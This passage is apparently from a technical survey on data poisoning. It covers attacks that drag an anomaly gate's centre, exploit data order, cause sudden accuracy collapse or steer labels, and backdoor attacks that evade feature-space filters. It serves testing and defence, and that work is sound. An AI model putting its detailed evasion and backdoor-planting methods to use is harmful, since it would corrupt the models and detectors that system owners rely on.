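The gate could instead store $n$ points and discard one whenever a new one arrives. Kloft and Laskov examined three rules for choosing which point to discard. If the gate discards a random point, the average displacement is the same as with constant fading. If it discards the oldest, they argue that the attack remains just as practical, because the attacker knows in advance which point the gate will discard.

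Under the greedy attack, discarding the oldest point helps the attacker more than constant fading does. The first $n$ poisoned inputs replace only honest points, which were holding the centre back. After that, the window contains only a trail of poisoned points. The newest point is one radius ahead of the centre and the centre is about halfway along the trail, so the trail is about two radii long and the ball moves about two radii for every $n$ inputs.

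The table gives the number of poisoned inputs needed when $n = 1{,}000$ and the attacker sends everything the gate receives.

| Displacement | Keeps everything | Fades at a constant rate | Discards the oldest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 radii | 197 | 180 | 166 |
| 1 radius | 1,718 | 1,000 | 693 |
| 5 radii | 147,400 | 5,000 | 2,670 |

The third rule discards the stored point closest to the new one. This preserves variety and stops the simplest attack, in which the attacker keeps sending inputs to the same part of the boundary. Each input mostly replaces the one before it, so the centre hardly moves. An attacker can do better by finding, for each stored point, the accepted input that would replace it with the largest gain, and then sending the best of these. The attacker also has to replace honest points before the ball moves too far from them, because a point that no accepted input can displace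 stays in the average permanently and slows the attack.

Kloft and Laskov simulated this attack on 100 stored points from a bell-shaped distribution in 2 to 100 dimensions. The displacement still grew linearly. In two dimensions it grew about as slowly as against a gate that keeps everything, but in high dimensions it grew faster than against constant fading. They explain the difference with a rough calculation. If each of $n$ stored points sits in its own ball, and the balls together fill an acceptance region of radius $r$, each ball has a radius of about $r\,n^{-1/d}$ in $d$ dimensions. For 100 points that is $0.1r$ in two dimensions and $0.95r$ in a hundred. In high dimensions, a new input can therefore lie almost a full radius $r$ from the point it replaces.

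### An attacker with a limited share

So far the attacker has supplied every input. A deployed gate also receives honest inputs, and these pull the centre back. Suppose each input is poisoned with probability $\nu$ and the gate fades old data at a constant rate. A poisoned input moves the centre forward by $1/n$ of a radius. An honest one moves it back by $D/n$ on average, because honest inputs still average out at the original centre. The expected displacement therefore follows

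$$E[D_{i+1}] = \left(1-\frac{1-\nu}{n}\right)E[D_i] + \frac{\nu}{n}$$

where $i$ now counts all inputs, honest and poisoned. Starting from zero, this gives

$$E[D_i] = \frac{\nu}{1-\nu}\left[1-\left(1-\frac{1-\nu}{n}\right)^{i}\right]$$

The bracket approaches one as the attack continues, so the displacement levels off at $\nu/(1-\nu)$, where the two pulls balance. An attacker with 5% of the stream reaches 0.05 radii, one with 10% reaches 0.11, and one with half reaches a full radius. The derivation agrees with the theorem that Kloft and Laskov prove. A target further from the boundary than this limit stays out of reach on average, however long the attack lasts. (The published paper prints this condition the wrong way round at one point.)

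The limit doesn't depend on the memory length $n$. A longer memory only delays the attacker and reduces random variation. For an attacker with 10% of the stream, the paper's bound on the variance gives a long-run standard deviation of at most about 0.025 radii when $n$ is 1,000 and about 0.08 when $n$ is 100. With a short memory, the centre could therefore reach a target somewhat beyond the limit by chance, and a patient attacker can wait for this.

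### Watching for rejected honest inputs

This calculation assumes that the gate accepts every honest input. As the ball moves, some honest inputs on the far side may fall outside it. Those inputs would no longer pull the centre back, so the attack would speed up.

Kloft and Laskov therefore add a safeguard. The gate monitors its false positive rate. If this exceeds a limit $\alpha$, the gate returns to a saved safe state. The limit on expected displacement then becomes

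$$E[D] \;\le\; \frac{\nu+\alpha(1-\nu)}{(1-\nu)(1-\alpha)} \;=\; \frac{1}{(1-\nu)(1-\alpha)}-1$$

The product $(1-\nu)(1-\alpha)$ is the smallest share of the stream that can be both honest and accepted. The formula counts rejected honest inputs as if the attacker controlled them. For an attacker with 10% of the stream, the bound is 0.117 radii if $\alpha$ is 0.5%, 0.17 if it is 5% and 0.39 if it is 20%. A small $\alpha$ keeps the displacement close to the 0.11 of the simpler model. The proof also assumes that honest data are symmetric around the original centre along the attack direction, so that a reset does not itself help the attacker.

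The gate can't measure this rate directly from the live stream, because the inputs aren't labeled as honest or poisoned. In their experiments, Kloft and Laskov measured it on a separate sample of honest traffic. For practical use, they suggest holding back new data, perhaps for 24 hours, and training on it only after estimating the rate with confidence.

### Tests on web traffic

Kloft and Laskov tested these predictions on ten days of web requests recorded at a German research institute. They drew 2,950 honest requests and added 69 attack instances from 20 known exploits, which are inputs that make a vulnerable program run harmful code. The detector represented each request by the three-byte sequences it contained. This representation has almost 17 million possible dimensions, but about 250 captured 99% of the variation among 1,000 requests.

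In the first experiment, the attacker supplied all the new traffic. The gate stored 250 requests and, for each new one, discarded the nearest stored request. The attacks succeeded after the attacker had sent poison equal to 2% to 35% of the stored requests. Progress was linear but only about half as fast as constant fading would predict. The attacker could not choose points freely, because each had to correspond to a valid request.

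These exploits were easy targets because they lay close to normal traffic, between 0.058 and 0.179 radii outside the ball. At such short distances, perfect memory makes the attacker do less than 10% more work than constant fading does. Its exponential protection would matter only for a target much further away.

A limit on the attacker's share was more effective. Solving $\nu/(1-\nu) = D$ for each exploit gave a required share of all traffic that ranged from 5.5% for the nearest exploit to 15.2% for the furthest. Kloft and Laskov then simulated these two cases. The attack succeeded with 6% of the traffic and failed with 4.5% for the nearest exploit, and succeeded with 16% and failed with 14% for the furthest. They judged a false positive limit of 0.5% practical for this system, whose initial false positive rate was 0.1%.

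The test results closely match the theory, but the simulation guaranteed the theory's most important assumption, that the average of the honest requests doesn't change over time, by drawing those requests repeatedly from the same fixed pool. The results therefore confirm the formula for stable traffic, but they don't test how the gate behaves when it has to adapt to a change in honest requests, which is the usual reason for refitting it.

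### If honest data move

The theory assumes that the attacker knows the algorithm and the exact position of the centre at every step. Most attackers know less, so the bounds are safer to rely on. The other two main assumptions, a stable honest mean and a single centre, can make the bounds too optimistic.

If the honest mean moves by $m$ radii towards the attacker's target and the gate still accepts the honest inputs, the centre settles at $m + \nu/(1-\nu)$ instead of $\nu/(1-\nu)$. The attacker does nothing to produce the extra $m$. The false positive safeguard also becomes less reliable, because honest change, like an attack, makes the gate reject honest inputs. A reset would then return the gate to an outdated centre, where it may reject even more of them. The owner can raise $\alpha$ to let the gate adapt, but this also loosens the bound on the attacker.

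The attacker's share of traffic can vary even if the kinds of requests honest users send do not. For example, an attacker who sends 100 requests an hour supplies 5% of the traffic during the day, when honest users send 1,900 an hour, but half of it at night, when honest users send only 100. With $n = 1{,}000$, the gate receives 1,600 requests over an eight-hour night, and the attacker can move the centre by about 0.55 radii on average, even if the gate accepts every honest request. That is about ten times the limit calculated from the daytime share. The owner needs to bound the attacker's share over a period no longer than the gate's memory.

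Gates with several centres have a similar weakness. Suppose each cluster of normal traffic has its own ball, and one cluster receives 2% of the honest inputs. An attacker who controls 1% of the whole stream and sends all of it to that cluster supplies about a third of the cluster's inputs. The attacker can then drag that ball up to about half a radius, rather than the 0.01 radius calculated from a 1% share.

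Slow poisoning can also resemble legitimate change. Nelson tested a "Boiling Frog" attack on a detector that relearned the main patterns of traffic on a US backbone network every week. The attacker added junk traffic and increased its volume each week by 1%, 2%, 5% or 15%. With the two faster schedules, the detector missed significantly more attacks within a few weeks. The slower schedules took many weeks to have the same effect but were harder to notice.

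### Recent work on refitted detectors

Newer detectors often measure distance in a space learned by a neural network, so refitting can change the whole space as well as the centre. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, tested the effect of retraining such a detector once on poisoned data. Their system does the opposite of a familiarity gate, training on the samples that look most unusual after people check their labels. The attacker added a trigger to harmless programs, which kept their correct labels. An attack succeeded if the retrained classifier judged malware with the trigger to be harmless and the drift detector did not rank it among the 500 most unusual samples.

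Adding more poison sometimes lowered the success rate, which cannot happen in the simple centroid model. One detector, CADE, compresses each program into a few numbers and learns to reconstruct the program from them, so it has to keep the poisoned programs distinct. Yang and colleagues argue that there is too little room to do this near the centre of the harmless class, so CADE pushes the poisoned programs outwards. With eight numbers per program, increasing the poison from 100 to 1,000 programs raised their average distance from that centre from 1.15 to 2.33 in one setting. With 128 numbers, the distance fell slightly, from 0.63 to 0.59. The $i/n$ formula therefore can't be applied to a gate that relearns its features.

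Drift alarms, which signal that incoming data has changed, do not reliably detect poisoning. *Online AutoML* (2026), a study of classifiers for networks of connected devices, found that none of the drift alarms coincided with a poisoned sample when it tested flipped labels. In one test with added noise and a poisoning rate of 0.4, one of 24 alarms did, but that match does not prove that the poison caused the alarm.

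How long the damage lasts depends on what the system stores. In the centroid model with constant fading, the gate gradually recovers once the attacker stops, and about 37% of the displacement remains after $n$ accepted honest inputs. Some continually trained detectors instead keep a replay buffer of old examples and reuse them in later training. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) points out that a single corrupted entry in this buffer can affect every future update.

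According to *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026), industrial plants often rebuild their detectors periodically from selected archives instead of updating them continuously, and studies of continuous updating do not fully cover that case. For such a plant, the attacker's share of the archive matters more than the share of live traffic, and a short burst of poison can have a large effect if the selected records include it.

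## Testing attacks that use the order of a data stream

When a model updates after every input or small batch, its final state depends on the order of the inputs. An attacker can use early inputs to prepare the model and later ones to harm it. A check on each input or update can therefore pass every part of an attack that is harmful only as a sequence.

### Why order matters

Suppose a model has one parameter, which starts at zero and moves halfway towards each label it receives. If the label 1 arrives before the label 0, the parameter moves to 0.5 and then to 0.25. In the opposite order, the same labels leave it at 0 and then move it to 0.5.

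Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, write out this effect for $N$ steps of gradient descent:

$$\theta_{N+1} \approx \theta_1 - \eta\sum_{j}\nabla \ell_j(\theta_1) + \eta^2 \sum_{j}\sum_{k<j}\nabla^2 \ell_j(\theta_1)\,\nabla \ell_k(\theta_1)$$

The first sum is the same in any order, but the double sum changes with the order because it pairs each step with the steps before it. Each pair contributes little because $\eta^2$ is small, but the number of pairs grows with the square of $N$.

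They used this term to attack a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes, without altering any images. Reordering whole batches lowered its accuracy from 90.5% to between 78% and 80%. Changing which images shared a batch lowered it almost to the level of random guessing. Reordering batches did not lower a text classifier's accuracy, so the effect varies between tasks. They also planted a backdoor by choosing natural images whose combined update imitated that of poisoned ones. It worked 91% of the time, compared with 99% for a backdoor planted with altered images.

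A gate that scores inputs one at a time would have no basis for rejecting any of these images. However, this attacker controls the software or disk that feeds the learner. Someone who can only send inputs to a deployed system has much less influence over the order in which the learner sees them.

### Choosing places in the stream

In *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, Wang and Chaudhuri (2018) studied an attacker who may alter at most $K$ of the $T$ examples in a stream and has to decide which. Trying every choice is infeasible, since there are about $6\times10^{139}$ ways to choose 100 examples from a stream of 1,000.

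Their *semi-online* attacker cares only about the model at the end of the stream, as when an owner trains on a stream and then deploys the result. Their *fully online* attacker wants the model to perform badly throughout, because people use it while it learns. Both need to know how much an example $x_i$ affects a later model:

$$\frac{\partial \theta_T}{\partial x_i} = \frac{\partial \theta_T}{\partial \theta_{T-1}}\cdots\frac{\partial \theta_{i+2}}{\partial \theta_{i+1}}\,\frac{\partial \theta_{i+1}}{\partial x_i}$$

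The last factor is the example's immediate effect, and the others measure how much of that effect survives each later update. As in the influence attack on fixed datasets, the attacker moves the example along this slope and returns it to the acceptance region whenever it leaves, so the filter limits every step of the search.

Wang and Chaudhuri narrowed the choice of positions in three ways. The incremental attack repeatedly changes whichever example has the steepest slope. The interval attack searches for the best run of $K$ consecutive examples. The teach-and-reinforce attack makes some of its changes at the start to teach the model the wrong rule, then spreads the rest evenly to stop clean data from correcting it. With 100 changes in 1,000 examples, it might alter the first 20 and then every 13th.

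Attacks that used the order of the data did significantly more damage than those that ignored it. Semi-online attacks did more harm than fully online ones, and learners whose step size shrank quickly were more vulnerable, probably because early poison moves the model while its steps are large and later clean examples can no longer undo the change. Owners often shrink the step size to make a model stable, so a test with a constant step size could miss this weakness.

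### Four gates on an online learner

Wang and colleagues then tested four gates against these attackers, with logistic regression as the learner. The owner sets the data-based gates using clean examples that the attacker cannot touch, but the attacker knows exactly which inputs these gates accept. In the simplest attack, every poisoned input points from the current model towards the target model, and the attacker rescales it until the gate accepts it.

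The attack is fast when the gate accepts inputs close to the origin in that direction. The table gives the conditions for each gate for a semi-online attacker with a chosen target.

| Gate | What it accepts | When the attack is fast | When no attack can reach the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm limit | Inputs up to a fixed length | Always | Never |
| Labelling oracle | Inputs up to a fixed length, with a label from someone else | The labels allow short inputs that push towards the target | The labels keep every push on the wrong side |
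| Distance to centroid | Inputs near their class average | The threshold exceeds the distance from the origin to the nearer class average | The threshold is small and both classes push away from the target |
| Slab | Inputs near their class average along the line between the classes | The slab for either class contains the origin | Neither slab contains the origin and the target opposes the direction between the classes |

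For small norm limits, halving the permitted length roughly doubles the number of inputs that the attacker needs.

With a labelling oracle, the attacker supplies an input and a person or another system labels it. Suppose the correct label depends only on the sign of the first of two features, and the model has learned this rule as $\theta = (1,0)$. Correctly labelled examples cannot reverse the model to $(-1,0)$, because each one raises the first weight or leaves it unchanged. But the attacker can reach $(1.1, 5)$ with short inputs in the direction $(0.1, 5)$, all correctly labelled as positive. This tilts the model's boundary by about 78 degrees, so it misclassifies about 43% of honest inputs if they are spread evenly in all directions. Wang and colleagues analysed this gate only in theory because they had no suitable labelling functions for their datasets.

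The centroid gate and the slab gate differ most when there are many features. With 784 independent features of variance one, a centroid gate has to accept inputs about 28 units from their class average. If the class averages lie three units either side of the origin along one axis, the gate also accepts the origin. A slab gate with a threshold of 1.3 units along that axis passes about 80% of honest inputs but excludes the origin by a wide margin.

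Experiments by Wang and colleagues support this reasoning. They used data on breast cancer, film reviews, handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, and tried to reverse the trained model with 80 to 200 poisoned inputs at the end of the stream. The norm limit was the weakest gate and the slab gate was the strongest. In some cases the slab gate blocked the attacks while accepting 70% to 80% of clean inputs. An attack adapted from Koh and colleagues, which had beaten many filters on fixed datasets, had little effect because it ignored the order of the inputs. Testing with only that attack would have made all the gates look much safer than they were.

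The slab result is limited because the attacker could not influence the data that set the gate. Also, a gate that prevents a complete reversal may still permit a different harmful model, such as the decoys that Koh and colleagues used.

The outcome of a fully online attack also depends on how fast clean data repair the model. Wang and colleagues proved this with two artificial tasks, both with a norm limit and one poisoned input for every ten clean ones. In the first, each input is either 1 or −1 and its sign gives the label. The attacker can cause errors on at most 10% of clean inputs. The second has 10,000 features, and each clean input involves only one of them. The attacker can, with a probability above 99%, cause errors on at least half of the first million clean inputs, because a poisoned input can shift all 10,000 weights at once while each clean input corrects only one.

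The test streams contained 400 or 1,000 real examples, with poison in a randomly chosen 10% of positions. The attacks did the least damage on breast cancer data, which had nine features, and the most on film reviews. With weak gates, there were more errors on the reviews than poisoned inputs. The error was usually lowest when the gate accepted 70% or 90% of the stream, because a tighter gate discarded too many clean examples.

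### Preparing a model for a sudden collapse

The attacks so far usually lower accuracy a little with each update, so an owner who watches accuracy may have time to stop them. In *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021) designed an attack that keeps accuracy nearly constant and then destroys it in one update.

The effect of one update on a batch, which they call the trigger batch, is approximately

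$$L_{\text{val}}(\theta') \approx L_{\text{val}}(\theta) - \eta\,\nabla L_{\text{val}}(\theta)\cdot\nabla L_{\text{trigger}}(\theta)$$

where $L_{\text{val}}$ is the loss on held-out examples. In a healthy model the two gradients point in roughly the same direction, so learning from the batch also lowers the held-out loss. During an *accumulative phase*, the attacker changes $\theta$ until the gradients point in opposite directions. Each poisoned update combines a part that resembles ordinary training, which maintains accuracy, with a part that makes the product of the gradients more negative. The trigger batch itself can then be entirely clean. *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery* (2023) attributes the attack's stealth to spreading the poisoning over many model states, which avoids conspicuous changes to clean samples.

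In their best-known test, Pang and colleagues trained an image classifier on clean CIFAR-10 data for 20,000 updates, which gave 83.38% accuracy. After 1,000 poisoned updates the accuracy was 82.09%. One further update, on a clean batch of 100 images, reduced it to 27.66%.

This figure comes from a simulation of federated learning, in which many devices compute updates on their own data and send them to a server. The attacker altered the updates directly and did not have to find images that would produce them. When the attacker could change only the images in the stream, the final update caused a loss of 3 to 12 percentage points. Some of the larger losses also required a change to the learner's optimiser, which someone who only sends inputs cannot make. The loss was about 2 points when the attacker made small changes to only 10% of the images in each batch, or 6 if the attacker also optimised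 the trigger batch. These smaller losses are the relevant evidence for a gated learner that accepts inputs from outsiders.

Pang and colleagues modelled three kinds of monitoring. One tracked accuracy, and the attacker stopped preparing the model if accuracy fell below a tolerated level, such as 80%. Another used four anomaly detectors, two that compared an image's internal features with stored examples and two that fitted bell-shaped distributions to the features. These detectors scored images from the accumulative phase as more normal than images from an ordinary poisoning attack. However, the researchers only compared scores and did not show a detector removing images before each update. They also scored the altered images, not the direct changes to updates that caused accuracy to collapse to 27.66%.

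The third safeguard, gradient clipping, shrinks any update longer than a set length. The table shows accuracy after the last update in the federated simulation, and each row uses one attack strength.

| Attack | No clipping | Limit 10 | Limit 1 | Limit 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One poisoned batch | 41.12% | 72.07% | 83.39% | 83.68% |
| Accumulative phase, then a clean batch | 21.73% | 27.66% | 69.54% | 80.98% |

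A clipping limit of 1 stopped the ordinary attack completely, but the accumulative attack still lowered accuracy by more than ten points. The tightest limit nearly stopped both attacks at these strengths, although a stronger accumulative attack still reduced accuracy to 76.55%. Tight clipping also slows learning from clean data.

### Steering the labels

*Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, 2019) treats the attack as a control problem, in which the attacker steers a model that also responds to the incoming data. The attacker alters the current training item without knowing future items or the process that generates them. The paper's methods still produced nearly optimal attacks in experiments.

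Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (2023), in *Attacks on Online Learners*, solved a version in which the attacker alters labels and leaves the inputs alone, so a gate that scores only inputs cannot detect it. At each step the attacker replaces the clean label $y$ with

$$y^\dagger = (1-a)\,y + a\,y^*$$

where $y^*$ is the label that the attacker wants the model to predict. Larger changes cost more, at a rate set by a parameter $C$, and the attacker minimises this cost plus the model's remaining distance from the target. Margiotta and colleagues call $1/C$ the attack strength.

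For a linear model and very large batches, the model eventually settles at a fraction

$$d = \frac{1}{1+C}$$

of the way from the clean model to the target. If the target is the exact opposite of the clean model, the final weights are $(1-2d)$ times the clean weights. With $C=1.1$ the factor is about 0.05, so the outputs are tiny but all have the correct sign, and accuracy is 100%. With $C=0.9$ the factor is about −0.05 and every answer is wrong. Accuracy therefore collapses when the attack strength passes 1. A monitor of accuracy gives no warning in this case, but one that tracked the size of the outputs would show them shrinking.

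This critical strength measures how far the attacker moves the labels, not how many inputs are poisoned. At the collapse, every label is moved halfway to the target. If the attacker can alter only a share $\rho$ of each large batch, the critical strength rises from 1 to $1/\rho$. With a tenth of the labels it is 10, and each altered label has to move five times the distance to the target. A system that accepts only valid class labels would reject labels beyond the target, so in the large-batch limit an attacker who controls less than half the labels could not cause the collapse.

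Small batches help the attacker, who can fit the change to the examples in each batch. At $C=1$, an attacker who applies the same $a$ to a whole batch moves the model halfway to the target when batches are very large, about 55% of the way with ten examples per batch, and 75% with one.

Margiotta and colleagues also found that a greedy attacker, who looks only one step ahead, did almost as well as one who knew the whole future stream, but Pang and colleagues argue that greedy attacks limit the damage of each step. The two results concern attacks with different aims. An attacker can hold a model in a bad long-run state by looking only one step ahead, but causing a sudden collapse requires preparation that brings no immediate gain.

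The attacks caused the same sharp fall in accuracy in image classifiers, including large networks in which only the last layer kept learning. None of these learners had a defence, and the theory assumes that clean inputs all come from one unchanging source.

### Poisoning one task in a sequence

In continual learning, a model trains on a data stream one task at a time, such as successive groups of new image classes, and tends to forget old tasks. *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who supplies the training data for one task and knows nothing about the model or the other tasks. The attacker keeps the correct labels and applies a standard image corruption, usually blur.

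They split CIFAR-10 into five tasks of two classes each and poisoned the third by blurring every image in one of its classes. The table compares a learner that trains on one task at a time, using Learning without Forgetting, with one that trains on the accumulated data. The figures are final accuracies on clean test images.

| Classes | One task at a time, clean | One task at a time, poisoned | Joint training, clean | Joint training, poisoned |
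|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier tasks | 62.3% | 43.8% | 93.4% | 93.8% |
| Poisoned task | 50.2% | 41.9% | 93.6% | 46.2% |
| Later tasks | 63.9% | 50.2% | 92.4% | 92.7% |

The damage stays within the poisoned task in joint training, but in sequential training it also reaches earlier and later tasks, because the model learns from the blurred images without clean examples of other classes to counteract them. This spread depends on the training method. With an alternative called elastic weight consolidation, blurring the whole task slightly improved accuracy on the other tasks, though even the model trained on clean data was right only 18% of the time.

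Most filters are built on the assumption that poison is a small minority of the data, and Pawlak and colleagues argue that this assumption can fail here. In their larger test, on 100 classes, blurring half the classes of one task affected 5% of the whole dataset but half of what the learner received during that task. A filter that looks for a minority within the task may not find one. A gate fitted only to earlier tasks may flag clean data too, because new classes are supposed to look unfamiliar. Validation data from the same supplier offer the owner little help, because the poisoned model scored reasonably well on them and much worse on clean test images.

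The attacker needs nearly complete control of the affected classes. Blurring 80% of the images in half the classes did much less harm than blurring every image in those classes, so a modest supply of images from an independent source might weaken the attack. Storing 2,000 examples from earlier tasks confined the damage to the poisoned task, but Pawlak and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed all the stored examples were clean.

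They also built a detector that compares the model's internal activations before and after each task and restores the earlier weights if the change looks abnormal. With one simple threshold, it caught 80% of attacks that blurred a whole task and 60% of those that blurred half the classes, while wrongly flagging about 2% of clean tasks. The paper describes the test collection as 8% poisoned, but the reported accuracies fit 45 clean and 20 poisoned tasks. If only 8% of tasks were poisoned, about three in ten alarms would be false for the attack on half the classes. The attacker did not try to evade this detector.

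### What to vary in a test

A tester can begin by replaying the accepted inputs from a successful attack in several random orders. If the damage remains, the inputs are harmful in any order, and a better out-of-distribution score or a limit on how many are accepted might stop them. If the damage disappears, the order caused it, and the tester needs to examine sequences of updates.

Tests should place poison at the start of the stream, at the end, and just before people rely on the model. Pawlak and colleagues found that poisoning the first task did the most lasting harm, whereas Wang and colleagues put their semi-online poison at the end of the stream because it worked best there. The learner should use its real batch size and learning-rate schedule, since both change how much of the poison's effect survives.

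To test the effect of spacing, the tester should use the same number of poisoned inputs in two runs, once in a single burst and once spread over the stream. As with a refitted gate, the attacker's average share of the data can hide a burst. In the accumulative attack on CIFAR-10, poison makes up only 4.8% of all the training data even if every batch in the 1,000-update phase is poisoned. The tester should therefore report the attacker's largest share in any one batch, task, or stretch of the stream as long as the learner's memory.

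Testers need to keep measuring accuracy after the last poisoned input. A test that stopped at the end of the accumulative phase would have recorded 82% accuracy and missed the collapse one clean batch later. The tester can copy the model at intervals, update each copy once using a range of clean batches, and record the largest fall in accuracy. An owner could also try each real update on a copy before accepting it. This would catch the collapse, but rejecting the trigger batch doesn't undo the effects of the accumulative phase, and another batch may cause the same collapse. To undo those effects, the owner would need a model saved before that phase, at least 1,000 updates earlier in this experiment.

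## Testing filters that read a neural network's internal features

A network can learn a backdoor from a change too small for a filter on raw inputs to detect. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) changed one pixel in pictures of cars, labelled the pictures as cats and added them to a training set. The trained network then classified most other pictures of cars with that pixel changed as cats. Comparing the network's internal features, the values in its later layers, revealed the altered training pictures, while comparing pixels did not.

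To use such a filter, an owner first trains a network on all the data, including any poison. The filter removes the examples with suspicious features, and the owner trains a new network on the rest.

### Why poisoned examples form a cluster

The network classifies real cats as "cat" because it detects the features that cats share. It also classifies the altered cars as "cat", but in them it detects the features of a car as well as the pixel, and its response to the pixel outweighs its response to those features. The altered cars therefore tend to form a separate cluster within the class labelled "cat".

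Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) gave this explanation in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* and measured the effect on handwritten digits, with 10% of each class poisoned. When they sorted the raw images in each class into two clusters, the clusters separated clean from poisoned images with 58.6% accuracy. The accuracy rose to 99.97% when they clustered the features from the last hidden layer instead.

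Chen and colleagues' filter, activation clustering, compresses each example's features to ten numbers and splits every class into two groups. It splits even clean classes, so the owner still has to decide whether either group is poison. The owner can train a new network without the group and see how it classifies the excluded examples. If it assigns most of them to a different class, their labels are probably wrong. Comparing the groups' sizes takes less computation, and it works because clean classes split fairly evenly and poison usually forms a small group. The filter was almost perfect on digits, road signs and film reviews, and Chen and colleagues saw "no obvious way to circumvent the defense".

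The spectral filter of Tran and colleagues instead finds the direction $v$ in which the features of a class vary most. With $R(x_i)$ for the features of an example and $\bar R$ for the class average, the suspicion score is

$$s_i = \big((R(x_i)-\bar R)\cdot v\big)^2$$

The spectral filter deletes the highest-scoring examples, usually 1.5 times as many as the owner expects to be poisoned. The SVD filter that Koh and colleagues defeated uses similar mathematics, but it rejects points that lie outside the main directions of variation, whereas the spectral filter rejects points that lie far along the first of those directions.

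This works if the poison itself creates the main direction. Suppose a fraction $\epsilon$ of the class is poison, and the average poisoned example lies a distance $\Delta$ from the average clean one. The poison then adds $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)\Delta^2$ to the variance along the line between the two averages. If neither group has a variance above $\sigma^2$ in any direction, Tran and colleagues proved that the score separates the groups almost completely when

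$$\Delta^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\epsilon}$$

With 10% poison, the averages must be about 7.7 standard deviations apart, and with 1%, about 24.5. The constant 6 is not the best possible, but the formula shows why smaller amounts of poison are harder for this filter to find.

Tran and colleagues tested the filter on CIFAR-10 with 250 or 500 poisoned images added to a class of 5,000. Most of the backdoors worked on about 90% or more of the test images with the trigger. After filtering and retraining, their success rate was nearly always within about one percentage point of the rate for a network trained on clean data. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the method to models trained on program code.

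Other attacks soon showed that poison does not always form a separate cluster. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the spectral filter on poisoned images without a visible trigger or a wrong label. The filter was given the poisoned class and flagged 135 images in it, but for most pairs of classes it found none of the 100 poisoned ones. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that features also separate poorly for some subtle triggers, such as a single pixel on CIFAR-10.

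These filters are also harder to use in a gated learner, because the separation they rely on appears once the network has trained on the poison and learned to respond strongly to the trigger. The separation may be absent when a gate scores new inputs with an older, clean network. Such a gate could still catch a car labelled as a cat if it compared the features with the label, but a gate that ignored labels would treat the image as an ordinary car. To get the filters' protection, the owner would have to hold back accepted inputs, train a trial copy of the model on them and filter them before updating the real model.

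### An attacker who controls training

Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, let the attacker train the network as well as poison its data. The attacker adds a second network, the discriminator $D$, which tries to tell from the features $H(x)$ whether an input contains the trigger. The main network $f$ then trains to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(f(x),y) - \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_D\big(D(H(x)),B(x)\big)$$

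where $B(x)$ is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The first term rewards the answers that the attacker wants, including the wrong answers to inputs with the trigger. The second penalises the network if the discriminator can distinguish the two kinds of features, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

In one test on CIFAR-10, the trigger was a white square in 5% of the training images. After ordinary training, the spectral filter left 54 of 2,241 poisoned images in the data, and the backdoor worked 1.5% of the time in the retrained network. When the attacker used the penalty, 1,050 poisoned images remained and the backdoor worked 97.3% of the time. With activation clustering as the filter, the backdoor worked 1.9% of the time after ordinary training and 96.2% of the time when the attacker used the penalty.

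The poisoned images were the same in both cases. The filter failed because it took its features from a network that the attacker had trained. An owner who trained a new network on the same images would probably get features that easily separate poisoned images from clean ones, as in the ordinary attack. This threat therefore matters much more to an owner who builds a gate on someone else's model than to one who trains the feature network independently.

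### Hiding the cluster with data alone

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, studied an attacker who lacks that control but can alter a small part of the training data. The owner then trains a network on this data from scratch. Latent separability is the assumption that the poisoned and clean examples of a class form separate clusters in the network's features.

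In an ordinary backdoor attack, every training image with the trigger has the target label, so the network can learn the trigger as a shortcut, ignoring the rest of the image. Qi and colleagues add images that contain the trigger but keep their correct labels. If there are as many of these as mislabelled images, only about half the images with the trigger have the target label. A very strong response to the trigger would make the network misclassify the correctly labelled images. To fit both groups, the network has to combine the trigger with other details of each image, which makes the poisoned features harder to tell from clean ones.

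The correctly labelled images also weaken the backdoor. The attacker makes up for this with weak triggers in the training data and a stronger one after deployment. The training triggers vary too, so the poisoned images are less likely to form one tight group.

Qi and colleagues built two versions. The adaptive blend attack lays a faint picture over each image. In training, the picture has an opacity of 15% and a random half of its pieces are missing. At test time, the whole picture appears at 20% opacity, so a test image contains about 2.7 times as much of the trigger as a training image. Suppose, as a simplification, that the network's log-odds for the target class rise in proportion to the amount of trigger. If the weak trigger raises the probability of the target class from 10% to 50%, the full one raises it to about 97%. The adaptive patch attack puts one of four semi-transparent patches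 on each training image and two solid patches on each test image. It uses two correctly labelled images for every mislabelled one.

### What the filters caught

The main tests used CIFAR-10, with 150 mislabelled images per attack. They covered the spectral filter, activation clustering, and two filters from 2021, SCAn and SPECTRE, which also search for separate groups within a class. SPECTRE uses robust statistics, estimates designed to withstand some corrupted data. The first figure in each table cell is the share of mislabelled images that the filter removed. The second is the attack success rate after retraining, meaning the share of test images with the trigger that the network assigned to the target class.

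| Filter | Ordinary patch | Ordinary blend | Adaptive patch | Adaptive blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – / 99.9% | – / 89.0% | – / 97.5% | – / 76.5% |
| Spectral | 98.0% / 1.3% | 53.8% / 58.6% | 10.0% / 93.1% | 13.3% / 62.0% |
| Activation clustering | 100% / 1.1% | 0% / 87.8% | 0% / 97.5% | 0% / 76.0% |
| SCAn | 99.1% / 1.0% | 0% / 87.8% | 0% / 97.5% | 0% / 78.2% |
| SPECTRE | 100% / 0.8% | 96.4% / 5.7% | 0% / 94.8% | 6.9% / 69.0% |

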